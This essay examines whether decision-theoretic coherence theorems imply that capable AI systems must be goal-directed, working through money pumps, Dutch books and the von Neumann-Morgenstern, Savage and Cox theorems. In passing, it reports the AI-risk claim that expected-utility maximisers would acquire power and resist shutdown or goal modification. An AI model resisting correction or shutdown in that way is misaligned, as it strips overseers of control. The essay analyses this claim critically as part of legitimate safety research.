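# Do coherence theorems show that capable AI systems must have goals?

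## What is the charge, and what would answer it?

Coherence arguments, which come from decision theory, start from the observation that an agent whose preferences fit together badly can lose things it values and get nothing in return. The conclusion is that an agent that never loses in this way must choose as if it were maximising expected utility, which is the average value it places on the possible outcomes, weighted by their probability. Since the late 2000s, writers on AI safety have suggested that if a sufficiently capable system must choose in this way, it will have goals, and that a very capable system whose goals conflict with human ones could be dangerous.

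Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, sets out the usual case for concern about AI before listing its weak points ("x-risk" is short for existential risk, the risk of human extinction or something comparably final). The case begins with the claim that any given superhuman AI system is likely to be goal-directed, and Grace records three reasons people give for believing it. Goal-directed behaviour is valuable, for instance economically; training may produce goal-directed systems that nobody intended; and coherence arguments may imply that a system with some goal-directedness will acquire more of it over time. The first two are forecasts that don't depend on decision theory. Coherence arguments seem to offer firmer support, especially in their most ambitious form, in which goals follow from competence alone.

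That form is attractive because it would answer a long-standing complaint. Critics say much writing on AI risk simply assumes that capable systems will have goals, by starting from a definition of intelligence that already includes them.

### Goals in the definition of intelligence

The standard example comes from Legg and Hutter's *Universal Intelligence* (2007), which surveyed definitions by psychologists and AI researchers and condensed them into one sentence: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) still examines it among the main candidates for a definition that would fit both humans and machines.

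Legg and Hutter included goals in their definition of intelligence because they thought the intelligence of an agent with no objective would be "unobservable" and have no practical consequence, though such an agent might be intelligent in some abstract sense. Building the goal into the agent would limit each agent to a single goal, and explaining it in words would require the agent to understand language. So they placed the goal in the environment, which sends the agent a reward between 0 and 1 at every step. The agent's goal is to collect as much reward as it can. One environment might reward winning a game, and another might reward solving a puzzle.

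In Legg and Hutter's formal measure, an "agent" is any rule that takes the history so far (the whole sequence of observations, rewards and actions) and gives probabilities for the next action. A program that prints the digits of the square root of *e* qualifies. The measure scores a rule by the reward that arrives when it runs, and no term in it stands for anything the agent wants. Yet in their prose Legg and Hutter write of an objective that the agent "actively pursues". A reader who moves from the score to the prose will come to think of the system as having a goal of its own, but that goal comes from the definition.

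Other definitions of intelligence include goals explicitly. For the computer scientist Stuart Russell, roughly, an entity is more intelligent the better its actions serve "what it wants", given what it has perceived. By this definition, a system that wants nothing cannot be intelligent, however many problems it solves.

Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, objected to the model behind such definitions. When researchers treat an AI system as a rational agent, he argued, they strip away the content of human minds but keep the mind's role as the thing that decides, so the system fills "an inherently mind-shaped slot". His alternative is a coordinated pool of AI services that together might do theoretical physics and biomedical research, design spacecraft, and automate the development of the next generation of AI. Drexler held that none of these tasks differs fundamentally from translating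 a language or driving a car, which systems already do without anyone regarding them as mind-like. He granted that there are persuasive arguments for expecting mind-like systems to emerge, by design or by accident, but disputed how much of the space of capable systems they occupy.

Developers have moved towards agents since then. According to *Agency in Humans and AI* (2026), a working paper whose contributors include the philosopher Peter Railton, AI development increasingly draws on systems' capacity to act upon the world and with other agents, which gives them abilities that passive systems lack. This is evidence against any forecast that AI will remain a set of passive tools. But it supports the critics' conceptual point, since a capacity that only some AI systems have can hardly be part of what "intelligent" means. Some people who otherwise disagree with the critics also accept that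 point. *Reply to Jebari and Lundborg on Artificial Superintelligence* disagrees with the pair on other matters but agrees that agency must be separated from intelligence, and says that doing so will mean moving beyond Legg and Hutter's definition.

In *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, Müller and Cannon (2021) raised a related objection. They reconstructed the argument for existential risk from two premises. The first is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would escape human control. The second, the orthogonality thesis, is that any level of intelligence can go with any goals. They argued that the first premise is plausible if "intelligence" means *general* intelligence, the human kind but more of it, while the second needs *instrumental* intelligence, which is skill at finding means to a given end. If each premise uses the sense that makes it true, the argument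 equivocates. If both use the instrumental sense, it is hard to see why the system would escape control, since a chess program can beat every human without any information about the world beyond the board. If both use the general sense, the system should be able to reflect on its goals and revise them, as people sometimes do.

They challenge the assumption that a system's goals stay fixed, not the assumption that it has goals. But an argument that derives goals from competence can fail in the same way, if the meaning of "competent" changes between the premises and the conclusion.

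None of this makes Legg and Hutter's definition wrong, since people may define a word as they please and a measure of performance has to measure performance at something. But a definition can't settle what developers will build. Someone still has to argue either that future AI systems will be intelligent in a sense that includes having goals, or that systems intelligent in a sense that doesn't include goals will have them anyway. Coherence arguments are an attempt to do this.

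### Preferences, utilities and sure losses

In this literature, a *preference* is usually a disposition to choose, so an agent prefers tea to coffee if it picks tea when it can have either. Bales (2023) adopts this behavioural reading in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* because he wants to predict what AI systems do, and he can leave aside whether they have mental states. A *utility function* assigns a number to each outcome according to how desirable the agent finds it, say 5 for tea and 2 for coffee.

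To explain *expected utility*, Bales, a philosopher at Oxford, begins with money. A bet on a fair coin pays £10 on heads and costs £4 on tails. Weighting each payoff by its chance gives

0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−4) = 5 − 2 = 3,

so the bet has an expected monetary value of £3. Expected utility repeats the sum with two substitutions. Utilities replace pounds, because money is not all that matters in a decision. And the agent's own degrees of belief, its *credences*, replace the objective chances, which the agent seldom knows. For an act *a*,

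EU(*a*) = Σ Cr(*s*) × U(*sₐ*),

where *s* runs over the ways the world might be, Cr(*s*) is the agent's credence that the world is that way, and U(*sₐ*) is the utility of what happens if the agent does *a* in that case.

Using utilities instead of pounds can reverse the conclusion. Suppose a traveller has only £4, the fare for the last bus home. She might assign a utility of 1 to winning £10, −3 to losing her fare, and 0 to declining the bet. The bet's expected utility is then 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−3) = −1. Since this is less than 0, she maximises expected utility by declining, even though the bet is worth £3 on average. Someone who saw only the refusal could not tell whether she had reasoned badly or wanted to keep her bus fare.

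A *dominated strategy* is a course of action that is worse than another available one in some respect the agent cares about and better in none. For example, paying £5 for a train ticket is dominated if the next counter sells the same ticket for £4 and the buyer cares about no other difference between the counters.

A *money pump* is a series of trades, each acceptable to the agent, that leaves it with a sure loss. *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (AI Impacts, 2021, primary author Grace) gives the example of someone who prefers an apple to a pear, a pear to a quince and a quince to an apple. This person will pay a tiny sum for each swap around the circle and end up with the original fruit and less money. An agent is *exploitable* if the structure of its preferences leaves it open to a money pump. Losing money through ignorance, as a shopkeeper does by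 accepting a forged banknote, does not make an agent exploitable in this sense.

Finally, *goal-directedness* is the tendency of a system to choose whatever makes certain outcomes more likely, across varied circumstances. A cat that gets at the fish whether the fish is on the table, in a bag or behind a door is goal-directed with respect to the fish. A clock's hands reach noon every day, but the clock is not goal-directed, because it does nothing to make up the time if somebody holds the hands back.

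### Computing utilities and behaving as if

Bales distinguishes two meanings of the claim that an AI system will maximise expected utility. It can mean that the system contains explicit credence and utility functions, calculates the expected utility of each available act and chooses the act with the highest. Or it can mean only that the system acts as if it did this, whatever happens inside it. Bales uses the weaker claim, reasoning that the difference does not matter for predicting behaviour.

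A program can choose like an expected-utility maximiser without calculating expected utility, as a game that Legg and Hutter use for another purpose shows. In each round somebody tosses two coins, and the player guesses whether none, one or two will land heads. A correct guess earns a dollar. With fair coins, one head comes up half the time and the other results a quarter of the time each, so guessing "one" earns an average of 50 cents a round and any other guess earns 25 cents. A program whose only instruction is to guess "one" every time contains no probabilities or utilities and does no arithmetic, but it makes exactly the same choices as an expected-utility maximiser that values dollars and knows the coins are fair.

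If the coins are weighted so that each lands heads 90% of the time, two heads will come up in 81% of rounds and one head in 18%. The program will still guess one. A player that keeps a tally would notice the change and switch to guessing two, as Legg and Hutter expect of an intelligent agent. No record of play with fair coins could have distinguished the two players, so it takes a change of circumstances to show that only the tally-keeper is goal-directed with respect to the dollars.

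### The defence as a chain

Bales credits the computer scientist Steve Omohundro with first gesturing at the argument from avoiding losses, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, with developing it. As an answer to the charge about definitions, it has three links:

1. A competent system avoids sure losses.
2. Whatever avoids sure losses acts as an expected-utility maximiser.
3. An expected-utility maximiser has goals.

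If all three hold, and the terms keep their meanings throughout, then goals follow from competence and nobody has smuggled them in.

As Bales presents it, the argument for the first link is that people will work hard to make advanced systems competent, and that this work will remove exploitability because being exploitable undermines competence. The argument would be circular if "competent" already meant "good at getting what it wants". Bales starts from a suitably neutral description of the systems as ones that carry out cognitive tasks at a roughly human level, whether or not they count as agents.

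A loss is harder to define neutrally, because a system can lose only relative to preferences. AI Impacts therefore restricts coherence arguments to entities with preferences that their own choices might thwart, and it is not obvious that a translation program has any. If preferences are only dispositions to choose, they amount to much less than goals, and the argument must still show how goals follow from them. If having preferences means caring how the world turns out, the first premise already assumes goals, and the critics are right.

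Even a system with the right kind of preferences need not repair them. AI Impacts lists what would have to be true before the threat of loss changed the system from within:

- it can detect the flaw, which may consist in a relation among a great many preferences;
- the realistic chance of loss is large enough to make the problem a priority;
- the prospect of loss moves it towards coherence, and not towards some other conclusion, such as that losing the money was fine;
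- it is able to alter its own preferences.

The system's developers could change its preferences instead. But they would presumably want those preferences to match their own, and it is less clear that they would also be motivated by coherence.

The theorems are meant to support the second link, which is a claim about every possible departure from expected-utility maximisation. The fruit example deals with one departure, circular preferences. The link needs a similar sure loss for each of the others, without relying on assumptions that an AI system might not satisfy. EJT argues in *There are no coherence theorems* that no theorem provides this, and that looking up what the cited theorems state is enough to find the error. The dispute depends on the axioms, which are the conditions on preferences that the theorems assume.

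As for the third link, EJT observes that authors typically go on from expected-utility maximisation to the worrying claim that such systems will probably look goal-directed, acquire power and resources, and resist attempts to shut them down or modify their goals. Bales makes explicit the premise this step needs, that knowing a system behaves as if it maximised expected utility helps us make useful predictions about what it will do. There is reason to doubt that it always helps. Drexler points out that a system which takes no actions satisfies the conditions for maximising expected utility, and so does one that values every outcome equally. Defenders of the third link must therefore either show that competent systems are maximisers of a more demanding kind or add a premise about what these systems assign utilities to.

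The as-if distinction makes it hard to defend the last two links together. If an expected-utility maximiser is a system that actually calculates utilities for states of the world and acts on the result, it is fairly natural to say it has goals, and the third link looks safe. But the second link then fails, because avoiding sure losses depends on what a system chooses, and the one-instruction program in the coin game chooses perfectly well without calculating anything. On the as-if reading, that objection to the second link no longer applies, but the third link needs an explanation of why a system that can merely be described as a maximiser should have any goals.

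## How is the argument from avoiding losses to expected utility supposed to work?

Omohundro first made the argument about machines that can rewrite their own software. In *The Nature of Self-Improving Artificial Intelligence*, Omohundro (2007) claimed that self-improvement leads such systems to converge on an architecture that comes from John von Neumann's work on the foundations of microeconomics. Omohundro (2008) then described "drives" that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would have unless explicitly counteracted. Such systems would want to clarify their goals and represent them as utility functions, and they would try to act roughly as rational economic agents do.

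The shortest version is in *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro 2009), the transcript of a ten-minute lecture. Omohundro credits von Neumann and later economists with a theorem that any agent must behave as if it maximised expected utility, for some utility function and some subjective probabilities, or else be exploitable. His example is a traveller with circular preferences among Memphis, New York and Chicago, who uses up time and energy driving round and round. She loses even if nobody swindles her, though a swindler could profit from her too.

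The other half of the derivation, after circular preferences, concerns gambles. *Utility, social utility, democracy, and altruistic and moral behavior from unexploitability* (Smith, 2008) summarises it from the appendix to Omohundro's 2007 paper. Suppose an agent values one object at $10 and another at nothing, but will pay $6 for a coin toss that yields one or the other. A bookmaker sells it the toss for $6, then buys back whichever object came up at the agent's own price. He pays $5 on average, so he makes about $1 a round. The only price that protects the agent is $5, the average of the two values weighted by their probabilities.

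This result is weaker than the one about cycles, because the agent gains $4 in half the rounds and loses only over a long run, whereas the traveller loses on every circuit. Smith admired the derivation for needing hardly any axioms beyond a wish not to be "ridiculously exploitable", but noted that it seems to require money and agents willing to pay it to reach better states. EJT thinks the derivation also leaves out two of the axioms that von Neumann's theorem needs.

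Omohundro argued that markets and natural selection both tend to remove such faults, because trading partners gain by finding an agent's irrationalities and competing species gain by exploiting one another's. But he observed that these pressures act only on weaknesses that some competitor is already exploiting. A machine that inspects its own code can look for every weakness it might have and fix in advance those that don't take too many resources to fix. Smith applied the evolutionary part of the argument to people and concluded that humans should be utility maximisers to a good approximation. His own examples make this less convincing. Some orchids still trick male wasps into pollinating flowers that resemble female wasps, and Smith cited psychological experiments in which people do not maximise expected utility. He suggested that humans may not have evolved enough yet. That may be so,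 but if a species can remain exploitable for that long, we can infer little from selection about how coherent any particular species or machine will be at a given time.

Omohundro's starting point is more relevant to the charge about definitions than his theorem is. He defined an intelligent system as one that tries to accomplish a goal by taking the actions most likely to accomplish it, so his argument describes what happens to the goals of a system that already has them. He also thought that such a system would come to store an explicit utility function, and not merely behave as if it had one, because a system that expects its future versions to modify themselves should make its present goals very clear so that the modifications serve them. This reasoning also assumes that the system already has goals. Critics could accept all of it and still ask why the system had goals to begin with.

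### From self-improvement to any strong optimisation

Yudkowsky's version is more general. In *Sufficiently optimized agents appear coherent*, an article on Arbital, a website where he wrote about AI safety, he added taxi fares to Omohundro's example. An agent pays $50 to go from Berkeley to San Francisco, $50 to go on to San Jose and $50 to return to Berkeley, because it always prefers the next city to the one it is in. It ends up back in Berkeley, having spent $150.

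He argued that almost any optimisation process strong and general enough to produce a very capable system would tend to remove this behaviour. An agent that pursues goals would prefer to stop wasting the money. Reinforcement learning, a training method that strengthens whatever behaviour earns reward, would favour systems that don't waste it, and so would a process that selects the fittest systems from a population. The programmers might also notice the taxi bills and step in. This works even if nobody aims at rationality, as long as particular losses show up as problems.

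This comes closer to answering the critics, because some of these pressures could act on a system that nobody has assumed to be pursuing anything. But behavior is wasteful only by someone's standard. When the programmers or the reward rule remove the taxi rides, the money matters to the programmers or counts in the score, and the system may or may not come to care about it. Yudkowsky's later demonstrations avoid this difficulty by assuming that the agent wants something, and the assumption differs between demonstrations.

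### A penny for the same slice

The demonstrations come from *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017), which Yudkowsky posted more widely in 2019. He begins with someone who prefers onions to pineapple on pizza, pineapple to mushrooms, and mushrooms to onions. It is impossible to score the three toppings so that each preferred topping gets the higher number. But this objection would persuade only people who already think preferences should have scores, and Yudkowsky wanted one that the diner would accept too.

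The diner is about to receive a slice of mushroom pizza. He pays a penny to get pineapple instead, which he prefers. Before the pineapple slice arrives, somebody offers him a free swap to onion, and he accepts because he prefers onion to pineapple. Then somebody offers him mushroom for the onion, also free, and he accepts again. He now has the slice he started with and one penny less, so his strategy was dominated by keeping the original slice.

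The diner must want money for this to count as a loss, and he must care enough about toppings to spend a penny on them. Yudkowsky acknowledges this in his footnotes. If the preference for toppings seems too weak, he suggests imagining a stronger one, such as the wish not to have one's house burned down. If losing a penny doesn't seem bad, the penny can stand for the time it took to move the slices around, which an effective agent could have used to get something else it wanted. Whether the loss is money or time, the diner needs a consistent desire for something besides toppings. If he cared only about the topping on his final slice, he would have lost nothing by his own standards, however many times he went round the cycle.

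The demonstration doesn't show which topping the diner should prefer, since any of the six ways to rank three toppings without ties would have kept him out of the loop.

### Alice's fruit

A utility function has to show how much more an agent values one thing than another, which a ranking alone does not do. Yudkowsky derives these amounts from trade-offs, beginning with Robert, a hospital administrator who has $100 million to spend and cares only about how many lives he saves, counting every life equally. Suppose Robert funds a programme that saves ten lives for $6 million and turns down one that saves ten lives for $4 million. He could have switched and had $2 million left to save more people. If no such switch is available, his spending will look as if he had put one dollar value on a life, perhaps $500,000, and accepted every option that costs less per life and refused every option that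 costs more.

The price is an observer's description of Robert's behaviour, and he may never have thought of a figure himself. If he accepts every option below $500,000, refuses every option above $600,000, and has none in between, then $510,000 describes his choices as well as $590,000 does. Yudkowsky adds that the pattern is exact only when each option is small compared with the budget, since otherwise Robert may have to pass over a good option that he cannot afford.

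If Robert valued children's lives above those of the old, "save as many lives as possible" would no longer describe his aim. To show that the argument survives when an agent wants several things, Yudkowsky moves to Alice, who has 8 apples and 1 orange and makes three trades:

1. She gives 8 apples for 2 oranges, which leaves her with no apples and 3 oranges.
2. She gives 1 orange for 2 apples, which leaves her with 2 apples and 2 oranges.
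3. She gives another orange for 3 apples, which leaves her with 5 apples and 1 orange.

Alice has lost three apples and gained nothing, because she paid 4 apples for each orange and then sold one orange for 2 apples and another for 3. If an orange was worth at least 4 apples to her, she should not have sold at those prices, and if it was worth less, she should not have bought. An agent whose trades fit some fixed rate between the two fruits could not have ended up with fewer apples and no more oranges. The same holds with strawberries and plums added. Either some set of relative values fits all the trades, or Alice could have rearranged them and ended up with more fruit. Once every fruit has a consistent price in terms of every other, one can express all the prices in a common unit, which Yudkowsky calls utility.

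The argument requires Alice to want more of each fruit, other things being equal, and to want nothing else that the trades provided. She can't defend the trades by replying that apples are worth more to someone who has none. If she saw each trade as an improvement, and she also prefers 8 apples and an orange to 5 apples and an orange, then she prefers each of her four baskets to the one before it and the first to the last, which is the same kind of cycle as in the pizza example. However, she could have changed her mind between trades, or enjoyed the bargaining enough to give up three apples for it. The example excludes these possibilities by describing her as someone who wants fruit.

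### Three tickets

The argument so far has involved no uncertainty. To bring in probability, Yudkowsky supposes that an agent multiplies the utilities of uncertain outcomes by weights of some kind, and asks what rules the weights must obey. Suppose someone gives heads a weight of 0.6 and tails a weight of 0.7. He values an offer of 0.8 of an apple on heads and 0.8 on tails at 0.48 + 0.56 = 1.04 apples, so he trades a whole apple for it. If his weights add up to only 0.9, he refuses to trade one apple for 1.1 apples on heads and 1.1 on tails, because he values that offer at 0.99. The weights avoid both mistakes only if they add up to exactly 1, as probabilities do.

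The fullest example concerns conditional probability, which is the probability of one thing given another. Take the two events to be rain and a late train. An agent puts prices on three kinds of ticket, and will buy or sell any number of each at those prices:

- a rain ticket costs $0.60 and pays $1 if it rains;
- a conditional ticket costs $0.70 and pays $1 if it rains and the train is late, but the seller refunds the price if it does not rain;
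- a joint ticket costs $0.20 and pays $1 if it rains and the train is late.

The agent's prices express its beliefs that rain has a probability of 0.60 and that, if it rains, the train will be late with a probability of 0.70. The probability of both should then be 0.60 × 0.70 = 0.42, but the agent has priced the joint ticket at 0.20. An opponent who notices the mismatch sells the agent ten rain tickets and ten conditional tickets, and buys ten joint tickets from it. The agent's gains and losses in dollars are as follows.

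| What happens | Rain tickets | Conditional tickets | Joint tickets | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rain | −6 | 0 | +2 | −4 |
| Rain, train on time | +4 | −7 | +2 | −1 |
| Rain, train late | +4 | +3 | −8 | −1 |

The agent loses money whatever the weather and whenever the train arrives. A set of bets with this property is a *Dutch book*. It is possible here because a combination of rain tickets and conditional tickets can have the same payoff as a joint ticket. Someone who buys 0.7 of a rain ticket for $0.42 will receive $0.70 if it rains, which is exactly the price of a conditional ticket. The two together pay $1 if it rains and the train is late, and otherwise nothing. So the agent sells a joint ticket for $0.20 but will pay $0.42 for a combination with the same payoff. If it buys seven rain tickets and ten conditional tickets and sells ten joint tickets, it loses $2.20 in every case.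 This kind of Dutch book is ruled out only when the price of the joint ticket equals the product of the other two prices, which is the ordinary rule for conditional probability.

This agent has to want much more than the diner or Alice. It must want money, value a dollar gained exactly as much as a dollar lost, and be willing to take either side of any number of bets at its stated price. Yudkowsky concedes that newcomers would find these assumptions questionable and that offering such bets in real life is a bad idea, since the people who accept them may know something the bookmaker doesn't. He treats the Dutch book as shorthand for a longer argument in which the agent only has to prefer more apples to fewer. The Dutch book also constrains what the agent believes but not what it may value. To argue that an agent should weight utilities by probabilities, Yudkowsky uses the Allais gambles, in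 which a common pattern of human choices leads someone to pay two cents to flip a switch and flip it back.

### Coherent as far as anyone can see

In a footnote, Yudkowsky describes these as intuitive arguments that a coherence theorem ought to exist, and says that mathematicians would not accept them as proofs. The "professional-grade" theorems are elsewhere, and he says he doesn't know even 5% of the variants. He thinks the argument a reader is looking for, one that shows why an agent must weight utilities by probabilities at all, is the statistician Abraham Wald's complete class theorem, but he admits he doesn't know how to reduce it to a simple demonstration. The pizza and fruit examples therefore illustrate a pattern, and the general claim depends on theorems that the essay names but does not work through.

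He also accepts that no real system could be perfectly coherent, because considering every possibility in a complicated problem is impractical. Arbital gives an example from mathematics. Asked how probable it is that a difficult statement is true, a system might give a low answer. Asked later how probable it is that this statement and a second one are both true, where the second is very helpful in proving the first, the system might see how the proof would go and give a higher answer, without any new evidence from outside. The two answers would be incoherent, because two statements cannot be more probable together than either is alone.

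There are two ways to defend the argument against such cases. One is to find a standard of rationality for agents with limited computing power and show that advanced systems will meet it. Yudkowsky finds this plausible but says the standard is largely missing. He therefore prefers a weaker conclusion about what people can predict. If a human can predict that a system will make a particular mistake that leaves it worse off, the prediction must take little computation, so a more capable system could make it too and avoid the mistake. The system may still go round in circles in ways that are too hard for it to detect, but humans won't detect them either, so it will look coherent to them. Similarly, a beginner may be sure that a strong chess program plays imperfectly and still be unable to name a position in which it will blunder.

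This version assumes much less than perfect rationality and is the most defensible form of the argument, but its conclusion is weaker. It implies that people shouldn't base their plans on a capable system making some specific, foreseeable mistake that loses it a lot. It doesn't show what the system will do instead, and mistakes that lose the system nothing may survive, as Yudkowsky points out. He also identifies a further assumption in the last step, that if we cannot predict any particular violation, we should reason about the system as if it were coherent. He says he has not seen a relevant case where this would fail. But a system may depart from coherence in ways we cannot predict, and this could matter when somebody wants to forecast its behaviour in detail.

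Arbital also says that there are so many possible designs for a mind that the argument probably doesn't apply to some highly optimised ones. It adds that somebody might get a powerful system by running fixed algorithms on an enormous amount of computing power and preventing the system from modifying itself. Such a system may never have come under the pressures that remove incoherence. Yudkowsky concludes that a safe method of developing AI should not rely on advanced systems being coherent, unless it has other safeguards in case they are not.

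### Why the number of theorems matters

Even if each demonstration depends on special assumptions, Yudkowsky was confident of the general claim because he thinks many different results support it. He compares the theorems to "multiple spotlights all shining on the same core mathematical structure", and maintains that no competing theory of decision has a comparable family of results supporting it.

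The theorems Yudkowsky cites start from different conditions. Von Neumann's begins with conditions on preferences between gambles. Cox's begins with conditions on reasoning, including that learning two facts in either order should leave a person in the same state of belief, and ends with degrees of belief that behave like probabilities. Wald's concerns rules for choosing actions based on observations. On Yudkowsky's account, any such rule either matches Bayesian updating (revising probabilities on new evidence by the standard rule) from some initial set of probabilities or does worse than a rule that does. Someone who objects to the single-price bookmaker in the ticket example can therefore reject Dutch book arguments and still accept Cox's argument for probability.

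This is a reasonable way to argue, and it explains why pointing out an implausible assumption in one theorem has seldom persuaded proponents. The theorems' agreement supports the conclusion more strongly if they are independent. Some of them lead only to probabilities, so they add nothing to the case for utilities. Where several theorems share an assumption, they are all undermined if it is false. EJT objects to one such shared assumption, arguing that an agent might be unable to rank some of its options and still avoid every sure loss.

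The absence of rival theories is even weaker evidence. Yudkowsky acknowledges that humans have not studied these questions long enough to be sure that no better theory exists. He replies that this possibility alone gives nobody grounds to predict a specific incoherence. To do that, he argues, one would have to know the better theory, and it would have to lead the system into something like the circular taxi ride.

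The argument is still used, in a more cautious form. Levine (2026) gives a version in *Math for AI Safety*, a survey that invites mathematicians into the field. He states von Neumann's theorem with its four conditions and offers selection against exploitable inconsistencies as one reason to expect agents to behave as if they were maximising expected utility. Circular preferences make an agent poorer, so competition "may" favour agents that people can model well as maximisers, even if nobody designed them to be. His example covers only cycles, which violate just one of the four conditions. He also gives a reason that doesn't depend on coherence, which is that reinforcement learning builds an objective into training by scoring an agent's actions with a numerical reward. He warns in a footnote that the trained agent often doesn't adopt that reward as its own goal.

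Levine, like Yudkowsky, thinks the serious drawback of expected utility maximisation is the computing power it requires, since an agent that literally did it would have to search an exponentially large set of possible futures. He therefore also presents a model from neuroscience, in which an agent has a probability distribution over the observations it would like to receive and acts to bring them about. Part of this model is expected utility in a different notation. The rest places value directly on gaining information, which a pure utility maximiser seeks only as a means. Levine argues that the model suits agents with limited computing power. He does not argue that agents who depart from it lose money, so the model is a rival to expected utility without the kind of support that Yudkowsky says rivals lack.

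## What do the cited theorems prove?

The second link in the defence, that agents which avoid sure losses act as expected-utility maximisers, needs a theorem to support it. Writers on AI safety usually cite von Neumann and Morgenstern's expected utility theorem, two later theorems of the same type, Cox's theorem, the Dutch book theorems and Wald's complete class theorem. To support the link, a theorem would have to prove that any agent whose choices fit no utility function is liable to follow a dominated strategy. The philosopher Elliott Thornley, writing as EJT, reviewed these theorems in 2023 and concluded that none of them proves this.

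### The four axioms

John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern considered an agent that chooses between gambles and knows the chances in each. Write A ≻ B if the agent prefers A to B, and A ≽ B if it either prefers A or is indifferent between them. Write *p*A + (1 − *p*)B for a gamble that yields A with probability *p* and B otherwise. The four axioms are:

- **Completeness.** For any A and B, either A ≽ B or B ≽ A. The agent prefers one of the two or is indifferent between them.
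- **Transitivity.** If A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then A ≽ C. Height works the same way, since someone at least as tall as Bob is at least as tall as anyone Bob matches or exceeds.
- **Independence.** If A ≻ B, then *p*A + (1 − *p*)C ≻ *p*B + (1 − *p*)C, for any C and any *p* above 0 and up to 1. Someone who prefers tea to coffee also prefers an even chance of tea or soup to an even chance of coffee or soup.
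- **Continuity.** If A ≻ B ≻ C, there are probabilities *p* and *q*, both strictly between 0 and 1, such that *p*A + (1 − *p*)C ≻ B ≻ *q*A + (1 − *q*)C. The agent will give up B for a good enough chance of A, despite some risk of C, and will keep B if the risk of C is high enough.

The theorem is that an agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if some utility function represents them. A utility function represents an agent's preferences if, for any two gambles L₁ and L₂, L₁ ≽ L₂ exactly when the expected utility of L₁ is at least that of L₂ (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*). A result of this kind is called a *representation theorem*.

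The proof shows where the utilities come from. Suppose the best outcome an agent could face is a week by the sea and the worst is a week in hospital. Given the other axioms, continuity ensures that for any outcome in between there is some chance of the seaside, with hospital as the alternative, that the agent likes exactly as much. If it is indifferent between a week at home and a 70% chance of the seaside, the week at home gets a utility of 0.7. A week's camping might get 0.4. Now offer the agent a fair coin toss between home and camping. Independence lets us replace each prize with the gamble the agent likes equally well, so the toss is as good as a chance of the seaside of

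0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.55.

The toss's utility is therefore the average of its prizes' utilities, weighted by their probabilities. An agent that obeys the axioms takes the higher chance of the better prize, so it always takes the option with the higher expected utility.

None of this theorem's axioms concerns trades, opponents or losses, and neither does its conclusion. If an agent violates an axiom, the theorem implies that no utility function fits its preferences. Showing that the violation leaves the agent worse off requires a separate argument. Many writers nonetheless believe that the theorem is about exploitation. *AI prediction case study 5*, which assesses Omohundro's forecasts, attributes to it the result that other agents or the environment will be able to exploit any decision process that does not amount to maximising expected utility. *On The Independence Axiom* summarises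 the popular argument that the theorem proves anyone who violates the axioms can become a money pump, and that everybody must therefore maximise expected utility, since nobody wants to be a money pump.

The theorem also gives no reason to accept the axioms. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory*, many philosophers deny that rationality requires completeness, because they think rationality constrains the judgments people hold but does not require a judgment about every pair of options.

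### Probabilities from preferences

Von Neumann and Morgenstern took the probabilities as given, while the statistician Leonard Savage derived both the probabilities and the utilities from preferences. In his theorem, the agent chooses between acts whose results depend on the state of the world, which the agent doesn't know.

Preferences can reveal a probability. For example, an agent might choose between a bet that pays £10 if it rains tomorrow and one that pays £10 if a ball drawn from an urn is red, where 60 of the urn's 100 balls are red. If the agent likes the two bets equally, it behaves as though rain had a probability of 0.6. Savage's axioms remove the need for an urn by requiring the agent to have preferences about so many finely divided events that the events themselves provide a scale for measuring probability.

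The theorems require an agent to have many preferences, as well as preferences that fit together. According to *Decision Theory, Philosophical Perspectives*, the main representation theorems all show that an agent can be represented numerically if its preferences have a "sufficiently rich and coherent structure". An agent's preferences can fail to be rich without conflicting. For example, a system that has preferences about three outcomes and none about elaborate bets on the weather doesn't meet Savage's conditions, but his theorem doesn't imply that the system will lose anything as a result.

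The theorem of the mathematician Ethan Bolker and the philosopher Richard Jeffrey is also of this type. The agent ranks propositions, such as "it rains" or "I take the umbrella", by how welcome it would find the news that they are true. If its rankings satisfy the axioms, each proposition can be assigned a probability and a desirability, where the desirability is the probability-weighted average of the desirabilities of the ways the proposition might come true. Steele and Stefánsson (2020) point out in *Notes to Decision Theory* that these preferences do not determine a single probability function.

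A small example shows how this happens. In one description of an agent, a wet day and a dry day each have a probability of 1/2, with desirabilities of −1 and 1. In a second, a wet day has a probability of 1/4 and a desirability of −2, while a dry day has a probability of 3/4 and a desirability of 2/3. The average is 0 in both cases:

1/2 × (−1) + 1/2 × 1 = 0 and 1/4 × (−2) + 3/4 × 2/3 = 0.

On both descriptions, the agent prefers learning that the day will be dry to learning nothing, and learning nothing to learning that it will be wet. To get from the first description to the second, multiply each proposition's probability by 1 + D/2, where D is its desirability, and divide D by the same number. As long as every desirability is above −2, this preserves the preference order of any number of propositions. One observer could say that the agent thinks rain fairly likely and mildly bad, another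 that it thinks rain unlikely and very bad, and its preferences would not settle which was right. So even an agent that satisfies all the axioms may not have one definite set of beliefs and values.

Savage's theorem and Bolker and Jeffrey's, like von Neumann and Morgenstern's, prove nothing about losses. They show that if an agent's preferences meet certain conditions, the agent can be described as maximizing expected utility.

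### Theorems about belief

Cox's theorem is about degrees of belief, not preferences. It starts from conditions on those degrees of belief. For example, how strongly someone believes two things together must depend only on how strongly they believe the first, and how strongly they believe the second given the first. The theorem proves that the degrees of belief of anyone who meets the conditions can be rescaled into probabilities.

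Cox's theorem is not a result about losses, because an agent can meet its requirements and still be certain to lose money. For example, an agent's degree of belief in anything might be the square of its probability, so that for a fair coin it believes 0.25 in heads and 0.25 in tails. These numbers can be converted back into probabilities, as the theorem requires. But if the agent uses them as prices, it will sell two tickets for 25 cents each, one that pays $1 on heads and one that pays $1 on tails. It will then have to pay out $1 whichever way the coin lands, and so lose 50 cents.

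The Dutch book theorems do concern losses, though only for agents who bet at prices that match their credences. If an agent's credences break the rules of probability, a bookmaker can find a set of bets, like the one with the rain and train tickets, that loses the agent money in every case. The converse is that he can't do this to an agent whose credences obey the rules. When the prices are probabilities, each bet has an expected value of zero, and so does any finite collection of bets, but a collection that lost money in every case would have a negative expected value.

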